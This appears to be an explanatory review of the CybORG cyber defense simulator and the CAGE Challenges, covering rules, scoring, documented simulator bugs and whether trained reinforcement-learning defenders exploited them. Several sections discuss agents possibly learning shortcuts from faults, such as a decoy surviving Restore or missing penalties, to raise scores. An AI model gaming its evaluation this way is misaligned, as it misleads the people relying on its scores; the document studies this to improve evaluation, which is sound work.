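# Simulator bugs and unintended shortcuts in cyber defense training environments

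## What is a cyber defense gym, and how is a defender scored in one?

A cyber defense gym is a program that simulates a computer network under attack so that software can practice defending it. The word "gym" comes from OpenAI Gym, a standard programming interface through which a learning agent acts on a simulated world, observes the result and receives a score. The most widely used cyber defense gym is CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source simulator. Since 2021, The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) has used CybORG to run four public competitions called the CAGE Challenges. TTCP is a defense research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Entrants in the challenges submit a defender, the organizers run it against scripted attackers, and a leaderboard ranks the scores.

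People rely heavily on these scores because they have little other evidence. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, report that they know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried out such defenders mostly in simulation, and occasionally on small networks built for experiments.

### Reinforcement learning, and why it happens in a simulator

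In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, a partial picture of the network, and picks an action, such as wiping a machine. The simulator then returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is its rule for picking actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to higher rewards become more likely. An episode is one simulated attack of fixed length, and its score is the sum of its rewards.

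The agent learns whatever raises the reward in the program it trains on, whether or not that would protect a real network. If the program differs from a real network, nothing in training reveals the difference.

Researchers accept this risk because live and emulated networks are less practical for training. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) notes that attacks on a live network would disrupt its users. An emulated network, built from virtual machines that run real operating systems, avoids the disruption but is slow. The paper cites an earlier experiment on a small emulated network in which one episode took 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a million episodes run one after another would take 38 to 57 years. A simulator only tracks which machines the attacker holds and what each action changes, so it runs quickly on ordinary hardware. However, it must represent the target network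 accurately, as *Beyond CAGE* also notes.

### The rules of CAGE 2

The second CAGE Challenge, CAGE 2, ran from April to July 2022 and is still a common test for new defenders. A blue agent (the defender) protects a small factory network from a red agent (the attacker), while a green agent imitates ordinary users and sets off false alarms. The network has 13 nodes in three subnets:

- five user machines, User0 to User4
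- three enterprise servers, plus the machine that stands for the defender's own position
- three operational hosts and the Operational Server, on which the factory depends

Red starts each episode in control of User0, and blue can never remove it. To take another machine, red finds the machines on a subnet, scans one for services, breaks in through a service (the "exploit" action) and escalates from ordinary user rights to administrator rights. Firewalls block any direct path from the user machines to the Operational Server, so red must go through the enterprise servers. Once red has administrator rights on the Operational Server, it can use its last action, Impact, which disrupts the factory's work.

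Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, who work at the Australian defense laboratory that helped build the challenge, describe its three scripted attackers in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). B-line is given the layout in advance and heads for the Operational Server in the fewest possible steps. Meander has no information about the layout and tries to take over every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone.

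Blue chooses one of 145 actions at each step. Two of them, Sleep (do nothing) and Monitor (look over the whole network), need no target. The other 143 are eleven actions that blue can aim at any of the 13 nodes:

- Analyse inspects one machine closely.
- Remove evicts an attacker who has only ordinary user rights, and fails against one with administrator rights.
- Restore resets the machine to a clean state and works in either case, at a cost of one point.
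- Eight decoy actions each set up a different fake service, on which an exploit fails.

Red and blue choose their actions at the same moment, so the actions can conflict. The guide to the Alan Turing Institute's *CybORG++*, a repaired version of the CAGE 2 simulator, lists which action takes precedence. If red escalates on a machine in the same step in which blue applies Remove, the escalation takes precedence, but if blue applies Restore instead, Restore does.

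Blue sees a string of 52 bits, four for each node. According to the same guide, four zeros mean no sign of activity, and other patterns stand for a scan, an exploit in the previous turn, or an earlier one. Another pattern shows that blue has applied Remove, but not whether it worked. Most exploits have a 95% chance of appearing in the observation, so blue sometimes sees nothing when red has broken in.

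The rewards are all zero or negative, which is why Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, also call them penalties. In the formula that Kiely and colleagues give, the reward at each step is the sum of four terms:

- −0.1 for each user machine or operational host on which red has administrator rights, not counting User0
- −1 for each server on which red has administrator rights
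- −1 if blue used Restore
- −10 if red successfully used Impact on the Operational Server

A perfect score is therefore 0. One step of disruption on the Operational Server loses as many points as leaving a user machine under red's control for a hundred steps. The formula subtracts the 10 points on steps where Impact succeeds, but according to the Turing Institute's guide, the penalty continues until blue restores the server. This difference rarely affects the score because the scripted attackers tend to repeat Impact once they can, but it would if an attacker used Impact once and then did something else.

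### A short episode, scored

The following invented episode lasts 30 steps, the shortest length in the competition. Red follows the B-line plan.

| Steps | What happens | Reward per step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Red finds User1, scans it and breaks in with ordinary user rights | 0 | 0 |
| 4–6 | Red gains administrator rights on User1, then scans an enterprise server and breaks into it | −0.1 | −0.3 |
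| 7–8 | Blue tries Remove on the server just as red escalates there, and fails; blue then uses Analyse to confirm the intrusion | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| 9 | Blue uses Restore on the server | −1.1 | −3.6 |
| 10–30 | Red attacks the server again and keeps hitting decoys; it still holds User1 | −0.1 | −5.7 |

The rewards at steps 7 and 9 are equal, but for different reasons. At step 7 blue loses 0.1 for User1 and 1 for the lost server, and at step 9 it loses 0.1 for User1 and 1 for using Restore. Restoring the server is worth the penalty if it keeps red off the server for more than one step. Blue never cleans User1 and loses 2.7 points over the episode as a result. Restoring User1 once, soon after step 4, would have lost one point and saved more than two, provided red did not come back. An agent learns these trade-offs by trial and error during training, and they depend on the reward values and on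 each action working as the rules specify.

### The official CAGE 2 score

The organizers ran each defender against all three attackers at three episode lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps), with 1,000 episodes for each of the nine combinations. The official score is the sum of the nine mean rewards. Since almost every defender scored 0 against Sleep, six numbers decide the ranking in practice. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, list them for the winning entry, from Cardiff University:

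| Attacker | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −3.47 | −6.41 | −13.76 |
| Meander | −5.64 | −8.69 | −16.60 |

They add up to −54.57. The two 100-step results make up more than half of that, so the official score mostly reflects how a defender does in long episodes.

For comparison, a defender that does nothing scores −3,112.2, one that acts at random scores −2,015.61, and a simple rule that only ever restores machines scores −823.89. The organizers' learned baseline, trained with a standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), scored −95.47. Wolk and colleagues, whose own entry came second, report scores of −57.05, −57.29 and −57.46 for third, fourth and fifth place. Less than three points separated first place from fifth, so even a small fault in the simulator could change the order.

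### What changes in CAGE 4

TTCP released the fourth challenge, CAGE 4, in February 2024. The main change is that a team of five blue agents defends the network. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely et al., 2025) explains that a single learned defender does not scale well to a large company network. Four of the agents guard one security zone each, and the fifth guards the three zones of a headquarters network. Each agent sees only its own part of the network and can exchange eight-bit messages with the others. The simulator randomly picks the number of machines in every episode, with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines per zone, so a defender cannot memorize one layout.

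Actions now take time. Restore takes five steps, Remove takes three, and Analyse and placing a decoy take two each. According to the challenge's documentation, agents should wait for one action to finish before starting another. The simulator discards any action that arrives early.

The rewards also differ. In CAGE 2, blue loses points mainly for the machines red holds, while in CAGE 4 it loses them mainly when green agents cannot do their work or reach a service, and when red uses Impact. The number of points depends on where and when this happens. A failed piece of local work usually loses blue one point. The scenario includes two deployed military networks, each with an operational and a restricted zone. While the mission of one of them is under way, the same failure loses ten points in its operational zone and two in its restricted zone. Restoring a machine makes it unavailable to its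 user for a while, so a Restore can lose points even if red was never there. The code also deducts one point for each Restore, a penalty that Rice and colleagues found missing from the documentation's reward tables.

An official CAGE 4 evaluation runs 100 episodes of 500 steps against one scripted attacker, and the leaderboard ranks defenders by their mean reward per episode. CAGE 4 has longer episodes, a larger network and different penalties than CAGE 2, so scores from the two are on different scales.

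Two CAGE 4 defenders appear often in later work because their developers released both the code and the trained weights. KEEP, the defender of King and colleagues, represents the network as a graph of connected machines. It scored −193.68 on the challenge leaderboard, placing fifth overall and first among entries that did not rely on hand-written rules. H-MARL Expert splits the defense between a high-level policy and more specialized ones beneath it, and its developers report a score of −129.53 from their own 100 episodes. Rice and colleagues obtained similar scores when they ran both defenders again (−191.34 for KEEP and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert).

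### Faults, artifacts and shortcuts

Faults and artifacts in the simulator can affect a score in ways that have nothing to do with skill at defense. A fault is a place where the code does not match its documentation or evident purpose. The missing entry for the Restore charge is a fault, whether the mistake is in the code or in the tables. An artifact is any property of the simulator that affects scores and has no counterpart in a real network. Many artifacts are deliberate simplifications, such as B-line's perfect advance knowledge of the route.

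A shortcut is a way to score well that depends on an artifact. A defender that guarded only the machines on B-line's route would be using a shortcut. TTCP reserves the right to remove an agent from the CAGE 4 leaderboard if its makers gained an unfair advantage. That rule is aimed at people, but a learning agent can learn a shortcut without anyone intending or knowing about it.

A fault in the simulator does not always create a shortcut. It may lower every defender's score by about the same amount, or be in code that no agent reaches. A high score in a faulty simulator is weak evidence that the agent uses the fault. Better evidence would come from repairing the code, rerunning the same trained policy, and checking whether particular actions stop improving the score.

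Faults can sit in six places, and the consequences differ.

| Place | How a fault there can mislead |
|---|---|
| State transitions (what each action does to the network) | The agent learns to avoid a useful action that the code has broken, or to rely on one that works better than it should |
| Observation | The agent learns to react to a signal that no real sensor would give, or cannot learn to react to an event that the code hides |
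| Reward | The agent pursues something other than the documented goal, and a reader takes the score as a measure of that goal |
| Action timing | The agent's choices and their effects come apart, and a reader counts actions that never ran |
| Evaluation script | Two runs of one defender give different scores, and a reader takes the gap for a difference in skill |
| Training script | The agent practices on fewer distinct attacks than its developers intended, and a reader blames or credits the learning method |

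The first four are part of the simulated world. Errors there are normally present during both training and scoring, so a policy can adapt to them and score higher for doing so. An error in the evaluation script takes effect only after training ends, so it can mislead readers but can't affect what the policy learns. In CAGE 4, these places are spread across code by different authors: the CybORG simulator, the scenario and evaluation script that the organizers distribute, and each defender's code. Rice and colleagues read all of this code and found six defects, four in what the organizers distribute and two in KEEP's repository.

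## What was wrong with the CAGE 2 simulator?

The maintainers of CAGE 2 corrected two faults in August 2022, a few weeks after the competition closed. In October 2024, Harry Emerson, Liz Bates and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute reported five more in the paper that introduced CybORG++, their repaired version of the simulator. They called these the most notable of a larger number, and thought the bugs had probably influenced defenders' strategies. The institute's guide to the repaired code adds a sixth, a false success message from the Remove action.

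| What the code did | What it should have done | Documented in |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit failed on User3 and User4 | Let red break in through the vulnerable service | August 2022 patch |
| The first observation showed every host as scanned | Show no activity at the start | August 2022 patch |
| Remove always reported success | Report success only after evicting red | CybORG++ |
| The simulator identified the Vsftpd decoy as the Apache decoy | Treat them as two different services | CybORG++ |
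| Blue could not get rid of a Femitter decoy | Clear the decoy when blue resets the host | CybORG++ |
| Some hosts resisted exploits that supposedly work on them | Let those exploits succeed | CybORG++ |
| Only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty | Apply the same rule to every type of exploit | CybORG++ |
| Blue's observations missed many intrusions on certain hosts | Show about 95% of exploits on any host | CybORG++ |

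Some of these faults make the defender's job easier and others make it harder, so the list alone does not show whether scores were too high or too low.

### The two faults patched in August 2022

In CAGE 2, User1 and User2 lead red to Enterprise1, while User3 and User4 lead it to Enterprise0, according to the Alan Turing Institute's guide. An exploit that failed on User3 and User4 therefore obstructed one of red's two routes out of the user subnet, but it probably did not close that route, because the guide lists five exploits for each of those machines. A defender trained on the unpatched code would still have faced fewer attacks through Enterprise0 and had less practice stopping them.

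The other fault made the first observation of every episode show a scan on every host. Red has to scan a machine before breaking into it, so a scan alert is normally blue's earliest warning of where red is heading, but these false alerts gave no such warning. An agent can learn to ignore them because they appear in every episode. They become a problem when someone moves a trained policy to the patched code, where the episode opens with an observation that the policy never saw in training. The patched behavior matches the formal description of the game in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025), in which no host has been scanned at the start. Le and Stadler based the description on the documentation, the source code and their own experiments.

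Bates and colleagues, who described both patches, give July 18 as the deadline for entries, while the official call from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group gave July 11. Either way, the entrants trained on unpatched code. Bates and colleagues identify each version by its commit, a label for a saved state of the code: f12ff49 for the competition version and 9421c8e for the patched one. They trained the winning defender from scratch in each version, and its scores differed.

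### Decoys and exploits

A decoy works only if the machine runs the right operating system and the port that the fake service needs is free. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, point out that blue's 52-bit observation contains neither fact. An agent has to learn by trial which decoys work on which machine, and it can tell the machines apart only by their position in the observation. Most attempts fail, since blue has 104 decoy actions (eight for each of 13 nodes) and the Turing Institute's guide lists only 33 workable combinations of decoy and machine, leaving out User0. This makes a broken decoy hard to notice, because it looks like another unsuitable choice.

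Vsftpd is a file-transfer server for Linux, and Apache is a web server. The guide lists Vsftpd as a possible decoy on seven machines and as the only one on User4. Each decoy is meant to attract the exploit aimed at the service it imitates. If red sees Apache where blue meant to place Vsftpd, red may choose a different exploit, particularly as the scripted attackers rank exploits in a fixed order. The blue agent then learns how useful the Vsftpd decoy is from the effects of an Apache decoy. The documentation would not have helped anyone spot this, as it probably leaves out Vsftpd. Nyberg and Johnson found that it lists seven decoys while the code contains eight, and Vsftpd is not among the seven that Bates and colleagues name.

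The Femitter fault could have helped blue. Femitter is a file-transfer server for Windows. In Le and Stadler's model, Restore returns a machine to its original services and clears every decoy, so blue must use another step to put a decoy back. If a Femitter decoy survived Restore, blue could protect the machine for the rest of the episode with a single step. According to the guide, Femitter is also the only decoy that works on Enterprise1 and Enterprise2, and red reaches the Operational Server through Enterprise2. Of the six faults that the Turing Institute's team reported, this is the most obvious candidate for a shortcut. An agent could benefit from the fault without understanding it, by learning that placing Femitter early led to better scores.

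The fault could also disadvantage blue. If the old decoy still occupies its port, a second attempt to place it fails, so a defender that always places its decoys again after Restore wastes a step each time.

Red is weaker than the documentation implies when machines resist exploits that should work on them. Tables from two research groups point to likely examples. The Alan Turing Institute's paper lists two Windows attacks, BlueKeep (against remote desktop) and EternalBlue (against file sharing), for both User2 and Enterprise1. In Le and Stadler's table, however, attacking remote desktop gives red full control of User2 but no access to Enterprise1, and attacking file sharing does the reverse. If both tables are right, each machine resists one attack that should work. Le and Stadler include this behavior in their model without calling it a fault.

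The Turing Institute's tables list five exploits for Enterprise1 but only one, guessing SSH passwords, for Enterprise2, even though both machines have the same open ports and run the same processes. This could be another instance of the fault or a gap in the table. Real networks also contain machines that resist an attack, usually because someone has patched them. The resistance in the simulator is an artifact because the same machines resist the same attacks in every episode, so an agent can learn to leave them alone.

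### Remove, and a failure that may be intended

The false success message from Remove is the first issue on the CybORG++ repository's list of repairs. Most trained agents probably never saw it, because the 52-bit observation does not show whether Remove worked, and Nyberg and Johnson knew of no work on CAGE 2 in which blue used anything but this simplified observation. The message would have misled a developer who was tracing an agent's actions. It would also have misled a defender that read the simulator's raw output, which would then have turned its attention elsewhere while red was still present.

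Remove has another problem, which affects every defender. The Alan Turing Institute's team found that Remove fails when red has broken in through a process that runs as "root" or "SYSTEM", the accounts with full control on Linux and Windows. The team wrote that this may be a feature of the system rather than a bug.

There is a fairly good case for calling Remove's failure a feature. An exploit against a root process gives red full control without a separate escalation, and Remove fails because its rule is to work only against ordinary user rights. Le and Stadler model this as normal behavior. In a real network, too, stopping one malicious process is a poor way to evict an intruder who controls the whole machine.

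On Enterprise0, the Operational Server and the three operational hosts, the guide lists a single service, SSH, which runs as root. Remove is therefore useless against an intruder on any of these five machines. On others, whether Remove works depends on which service red used, and blue cannot see that. In Le and Stadler's model, an alarm looks the same whether red has gained ordinary rights or full control, and so does the result of Analyse until red carries out its escalation step. An agent can learn at most how often Remove tends to work on each machine.

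Even careful readers of the code disagree about the details. In the guide, User1's file-transfer server runs as SYSTEM and SSH runs under a less privileged account, which implies that Remove works after an attack through SSH. Le and Stadler's table lists the reverse, with full control through SSH and ordinary rights through file transfer.

The order of moves is also unsettled. The guide lists which action prevails in four kinds of clash, but says it is not immediately clear how the simulator carries out simultaneous actions. Le and Stadler say that blue's action takes effect before red's, though they admit this order may look strange. Their account explains three of the guide's four entries: a new exploit prevails over a Restore in the same step, a new exploit prevails over a decoy in the same step, and Restore prevails over an escalation. It does not fully explain the fourth, in which escalation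 prevails over Remove, because a successful Remove that came first would leave red with no access to escalate. The fourth entry does make sense for break-ins through root processes, because Remove has no effect on them.

Blue's commands fail on User0 just as broken actions do, but this is by design, so that red keeps its foothold. Blue's observation doesn't show that commands there are pointless. Nyberg and Johnson therefore prevented blue from acting on User0 in their own version, and also removed the decoys.

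### Missing penalties and missed intrusions

If red holds an enterprise server for 20 steps after an exploit that does not trigger the penalty, blue's score is 20 points better than it should be. The fault also changes what the agent learns. Blue still loses a point for using Restore but gains nothing immediately from cleaning the server, so the agent has a reason to do it only if red would otherwise cause damage elsewhere. The official ranking would not have shown this, because a neglected server and a well-defended one can produce the same reward.

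Part of the inconsistency may come from disagreement about when the penalty should start. Kiely and colleagues' formula penalizes blue only when red has administrator rights. According to the guide, the penalty applies when red has exploited a host, and Le and Stadler's formula also counts machines where red has ordinary rights. Under the Kiely formula, an exploit against a root process could bring a penalty at once, while any other exploit would bring none until red escalated. To someone who expected a penalty for every exploit, it would look as if only certain types triggered one. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute classify the behavior as a bug, and they may have seen penalties missing in other cases.

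The detection fault hides some of red's exploits from blue. Blue should normally have a 95% chance of detecting an exploit, but it should always detect SSH password guessing. That is the only way into the Operational Server, so blue should never miss a break-in there. On certain hosts, the actual detection rate was significantly lower than intended, although the paper does not say by how much. At a hypothetical rate of 50%, blue would miss half of the exploits instead of one in 20, and would have to use steps on Analyse to find them.

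In Le and Stadler's model, a missed exploit appears to blue as another scan. An agent trained with the fault could therefore learn to treat a scan on an affected machine as a probable break-in and restore the machine at once. That would be sensible in the faulty simulator, but in a repaired one the agent would often waste a point restoring a machine after a harmless scan.

### MiniCAGE and its equivalence test

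CybORG++ contains two programs: a repaired copy of the CAGE 2 code, and MiniCAGE, a much smaller program written from scratch to follow the same rules but run faster and be easier to inspect. The CybORG++ paper attributes much of CybORG's complexity to a design that allowed for later use with emulated networks. According to Nyberg and Johnson, the developers have since confirmed that work on the emulator has stopped.

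MiniCAGE leaves out CybORG's bulky files and complex processes and can run many episodes at once. In its developers' tests, it was 15 to 950 times faster than the original, depending on how many episodes ran in parallel. It can also train attackers. MiniCAGE changes the defender's problem by giving Blue extra information about past scans and decoys. It also replaces CAGE 2's eight decoy actions for each machine with one that automatically places the strongest decoy available, so an agent never has to choose between decoys such as Vsftpd and Apache.

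To check that the two programs behave alike, the Alan Turing Institute's team ran three scripted defenders (react-restore, react-decoy and sleep) against B-line and Meander in both. Each of the six defender-attacker pairs played 500 episodes of 100 steps. The rewards in the two programs had a correlation of 1.00, and the team reports that every result fell well within the standard error of its counterpart. The team concludes that the programs are equivalent, and says the three strategies together explore the full range of states and actions.

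The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few very bad scores can dominate it. It measures how closely the paired results follow a straight line. For example, three defenders might score −15, −25 and −900 in one simulator and −20, −22 and −905 in another. The correlation would round to 1.00, even though the first defender lost a third more points in the second simulator and the gap between the first two shrank from ten points to two. A defender that does nothing gets this kind of extreme score. The agreement within the standard error is better evidence, because it compares the scores themselves.

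Scripted defenders can reveal faults in anything that happens often. The sleep defender lets red attack without interference, so it thoroughly tests red's movements and the resulting penalties. If MiniCAGE gave no penalty for a common type of exploit and CybORG gave the full penalty, the sleep defender's scores in the two simulators would differ. The react-restore defender tests alerts and the Restore action in a similar way.

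The claim to have covered the full range of actions is doubtful, however. Judging by their names, none of the three defenders relies on Remove, the action with the most reported problems, and none seems to combine decoys with Restore. A test can reveal that a Femitter decoy survives Restore only if the defender places the decoy, restores the machine and then faces another attack on it.

A trained agent explores far more widely than a scripted defender. Each agent that Bates and colleagues trained played 75,000 episodes, varying its actions and keeping those that led to higher rewards. It could find a combination of actions that none of the scripted defenders tries, and then use it in every episode. A stricter test would train agents in one program and score them in the other, although the different sets of actions would need some translation. Random actions would also have tested more combinations.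 Bates and colleagues ran both programs with random actions, but only to compare speed.

### Which version did the test use?

The paper says that the test compared MiniCAGE with the original CAGE 2 environment but does not give a commit, so "original" could mean the competition version or the version patched in August 2022. If the version tested still contained the six faults, a perfect match would imply that MiniCAGE had reproduced the faults that affect scores, or that the scripted defenders had not exposed them. If the test instead used the paper's own repaired copy, the match would be easier to explain, but it would show nothing about the simulator used for the published scores.

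The same uncertainty applies to other work on CAGE 2. Nyberg and Johnson used a more recent version of CybORG instead of the competition code because they found it easier to use, and warned that their scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) tested the winning Cardiff defender against B-line over 100 steps and reported a score of −13.69. That is close to the competition result of −13.76 and well above the −15.99 that Bates and colleagues obtained after retraining the defender on the patched code. Hammar and colleagues may therefore have used the competition version two years after the patches.

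The Turing Institute team behind CybORG++ also checked its understanding of the code against their paper, and found little other literature to compare it with. The team reports that its tables of decoys, processes and ports agree with the paper. This supports its account of which services each machine runs, but not of how the actions behave.

Two papers that both cite CybORG++ may still have used different versions of the code. Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus*, a page of statistics on the repository, shows eight merged contributions and no numbered releases.

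## Did the CAGE 2 faults raise scores, and did agents learn to use them?

Two of the faults together raised scores. Bates and colleagues retrained the winning CAGE 2 defender on the version patched in August 2022, and it lost almost five points more than in the official result. Nobody has published an experiment that settles whether any agent learned to use a fault. The evidence is one speculative remark about CAGE 1 and a few studies of how the best defenders behaved.

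### The winning defender before and after the patches

Bates and colleagues used Cardiff University's winning method as the baseline for a study of rewards. The method combines a policy trained with PPO and a fixed rule that picks the most effective decoy for each machine. In each experiment, they trained the model from scratch 15 times, then scored it over 1,000 episodes at each length, as the organizers had done. The table compares their results on the patched version with the official ones.

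| Attacker and episode length | Competition version | Patched version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line, 30 steps | −3.47 | −4.232 | −0.762 |
| B-line, 50 steps | −6.41 | −7.596 | −1.186 |
| B-line, 100 steps | −13.76 | −15.993 | −2.233 |
| Meander, 30 steps | −5.64 | −5.624 | +0.016 |
| Meander, 50 steps | −8.69 | −8.894 | −0.204 |
| Meander, 100 steps | −16.60 | −16.996 | −0.396 |
| Total | −54.57 | −59.335 | −4.765 |

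Nearly nine-tenths of the change comes from B-line. Penalties against B-line grew by 16% to 22%, depending on episode length, while penalties against Meander grew by at most 2.4%.

Bates and colleagues do not explain this difference, but the exploit that failed on User3 and User4 is a likely reason. A failed break-in delays B-line on its planned route, while Meander can make progress elsewhere on the subnet. The other patch, which removed false scan alerts from the first observation, is a less likely cause. A retrained agent would have adapted to the new opening, and if anything the cleaner observation should have helped it. The extra loss against B-line also keeps growing after the opening, by about 0.025 points per step in the first 30 steps and about 0.021 per step after that. A fault that disturbed only the opening would probably produce a gap that soon stopped growing.

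A change of 4.8 points is twice the gap between first and second place on the CAGE 2 leaderboard, and larger than the gap between first and sixth. These gaps are based on the 95% confidence intervals that Kiely and colleagues give for the entries, whose midpoints add up to about −56.9 for the second-placed defender and −58.7 for the sixth. The retrained defender would have come seventh on the official leaderboard. The other entrants also trained on the faulty code and their scores might have fallen as well, so this doesn't show that Cardiff's win was undeserved. Nobody has retrained the other defenders, so the order on the patched version is unknown.

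The patches also affected scores more than most of the reward changes that Bates and colleagues set out to study. They tested six, including larger penalties and small bonuses for steps without any damage. Over 100 steps against B-line, the best reward change improved the score by 0.5 points and the worst lowered it by 2.1, while the patches lowered it by 2.2. Against Meander, two of the reward changes lowered the score much further, to below −42. A researcher who compared a new method on the patched version with the official scores could easily have missed a real improvement.

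### Why the patches are the likely cause

A retrained agent can score worse than the original because the method was copied imperfectly. To check for this, Bates and colleagues trained the same method in the competition version of the simulator, and they report that this reproduced the official results. Since only the simulator differed, the drop must have come from the changes to it. The check covers both patches together, so it can't separate their effects.

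The paper describes this check only in words. Its row of competition scores lists the official results, without standard deviations, and the paper does not report how closely the new agents matched them or how many agents the team trained on the old code. These details matter because competition entrants tend to submit the best of several attempts, whereas the patched scores describe repeated training runs. Picking the best attempt would make the official score look better even if the simulator had never changed.

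Selection probably does not explain most of the drop. It should have favored the official score against both attackers, but the Meander scores hardly changed. This argument is not conclusive, because the Cardiff defender uses a separate policy for each attacker, as Nyberg and Johnson note, and the team could have been lucky with only one of them. Kiely and colleagues' interval for the winner against B-line over 100 steps runs from −14.01 to −13.51, and the retrained score is about two points outside it. However, that interval accounts for luck in the test episodes but not in training. The claim that the patches lowered the score is well supported, but the 4.8-point figure is less certain.

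The −59.3 score also comes from a faulty simulator. The patched version still contained the faults that the Alan Turing Institute team reported in 2024, including the Femitter decoy that blue could not clear and the exploits that brought no penalty. Those faults may have affected the scores in both columns of the table, and a full repair could raise or lower the score. The team published no score for a trained agent in the repaired code.

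### An easier test, or a learned shortcut?

A fault can raise the score of an agent that trains with it in two ways. It may make the test easier, for example by weakening the attacker, so that any competent defender scores higher whatever it learned in training. Or the agent may learn behavior that raises its score only because the fault is there.

To tell these apart, researchers would train some agents on the faulty simulator and others on the corrected one, then score both groups in both simulators. The invented numbers below show how the four scores would look if only one explanation were true.

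| Trained on | Scored on | Easier test | Learned shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | −14 | −14 |
| Faulty | Corrected | −16 | −19 |
| Corrected | Faulty | −14 | −16 |
| Corrected | Corrected | −16 | −16 |

In the "easier test" column, every agent scores two points higher on the faulty simulator than on the corrected one, whichever simulator it trained on. In the "learned shortcut" column, agents trained on the corrected simulator score −16 on both simulators, so the faulty one is no easier for them. Agents trained on the faulty simulator score two points higher than those agents on the faulty simulator and three points lower on the corrected one.

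A single number can summarize the comparison. Take the advantage of fault-trained agents in the faulty simulator and subtract their advantage in the corrected one:

- Easier test: (−14 − (−14)) − (−16 − (−16)) = 0
- Learned shortcut: (−14 − (−16)) − (−19 − (−16)) = 2 + 3 = 5

For CAGE 2, the only two published scores are those in the first and last rows of the table, where agents were trained and tested on the same version of the simulator. The official −54.57 comes from an agent trained and tested on the competition version, and −59.3 comes from agents trained and tested on the patched one. Bates and colleagues trained agents in both versions, so they could have obtained the missing scores by running each group in the other version. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler report a score of −13.69 for the Cardiff defender against B-line. If they ran the original defender on patched code, this score would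 belong in the second row and would be evidence against a learned shortcut, because the defender would have kept its official score without the two faults. If they used the competition version, as the close match with the official score suggests, the result only repeats the first row.

A result like the one in the last column would still need a follow-up, since an agent can do badly in the corrected simulator simply because something there is unfamiliar. For example, a policy trained with the false scan alerts might respond badly to an episode that starts without them, even if it never gained anything from them. To show that an agent used a fault, researchers would also have to find the behavior that depended on it, repair that fault alone, and check that the behavior no longer raised the score. They would need many agents in each group, because two training runs of the same method can produce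 noticeably different policies.

Some of the failed exploit's effect on scores almost certainly came from an easier test, since red was weaker regardless of what blue did. The agent may also have learned to neglect User3 and User4, which would be a shortcut. The published scores do not show how much each contributed.

### Curiosity and the bugs in CAGE 1

The most direct suggestion that trained agents used bugs is a remark about curiosity in the same paper by Bates and colleagues. Curiosity is a technique that gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations it can't yet predict. An extra neural network tries to predict the next observation, and the bonus grows with its error. When the researchers added curiosity to the Cardiff method, its scores over 100 steps worsened to −18.13 against B-line and −18.97 against Meander.

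Earlier work had found the opposite. TTCP's *cage challenge* page lists Team Mindrake as the winner of the first challenge, which ran from August 2021 to February 2022. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Highnam and two co-authors, 2022) describes the team's defender, which has one policy for each attacker and a controller that chooses between them. Foley et al. trained both policies with curiosity and report that it improved the reward against B-line "by nearly double".

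Bates and colleagues suggest that curiosity no longer helped because Cardiff's rule for choosing decoys leaves the agent less to explore, and because the bug fixes may have eliminated unusual strategies that benefited from errors in the CAGE 1 code.

The second reason describes a plausible mechanism. A bug produces outcomes that the prediction network gets wrong, so a curious agent has an incentive to trigger it again, and will keep doing so if the ordinary reward also rises. But the paper does not identify a bug in CAGE 1 or describe a strategy that relied on one, and the two repairs it lists are to CAGE 2. Foley and Highnam do not mention bugs. They attribute the improvement to better exploration, which helped the agent cope with a partly random attacker and with actions that sometimes fail. They released their code and trained models, so other researchers could look for such a strategy,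 but no one appears to have published an attempt.

The team's next defender provides slightly more evidence. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a CAGE 2 entry that Bates and colleagues identify as the third-placed one, developed before the patches. Curiosity again helped against B-line but not against Meander. In their best training episodes, agents without curiosity leveled off at a score of about −9, while curious agents stayed at that level for a while and then jumped to about −1.

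A sudden jump suggests that the agents discovered something, possibly a bug, but a well-placed decoy that stopped B-line near the start of its route would produce the same jump. The two faults patched in August 2022 are poor candidates because blue triggers neither. One limits what red can do, and the other only changes the first observation. The Femitter decoy is a better candidate, since an agent could discover by exploring that it survives a Restore. However, that fault was still in the code when Bates and colleagues found that curiosity did not help, so its repair can't explain that result. Cardiff's decoy rule is the simpler explanation.

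### Were the agents really defending the network?

Foley and colleagues asked whether their agents were defending the network or pursuing an unintended objective that also scored well. They hid one kind of information at a time from the trained agents and measured how their scores changed. The mean score of the agent that defended against Meander fell from about −18 to −781 without information about red's access to machines, and to −45 without information about scans. They also applied SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, which also showed that information about red's access mattered most. They concluded that the agents were aware that they had to remove attackers from the machines.

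These tests are good evidence that the agents responded to intrusions, but they can't rule out that the agents also used a fault. An agent that promptly restores compromised machines would depend just as heavily on information about red's access if it also benefited from a Femitter decoy that survives each Restore.

The two agents that defended against B-line received an extra input showing whether blue's previous action had succeeded. Foley and colleagues justify this input with the example of an agent that tries to remove an attacker, fails and has to adjust. However, a known fault in the code of that time made Remove always report success. The extra input probably came from the simulator's own message, in which case it showed success even after a failed Remove. These two agents therefore probably saw the false message, unlike other CAGE 2 defenders.

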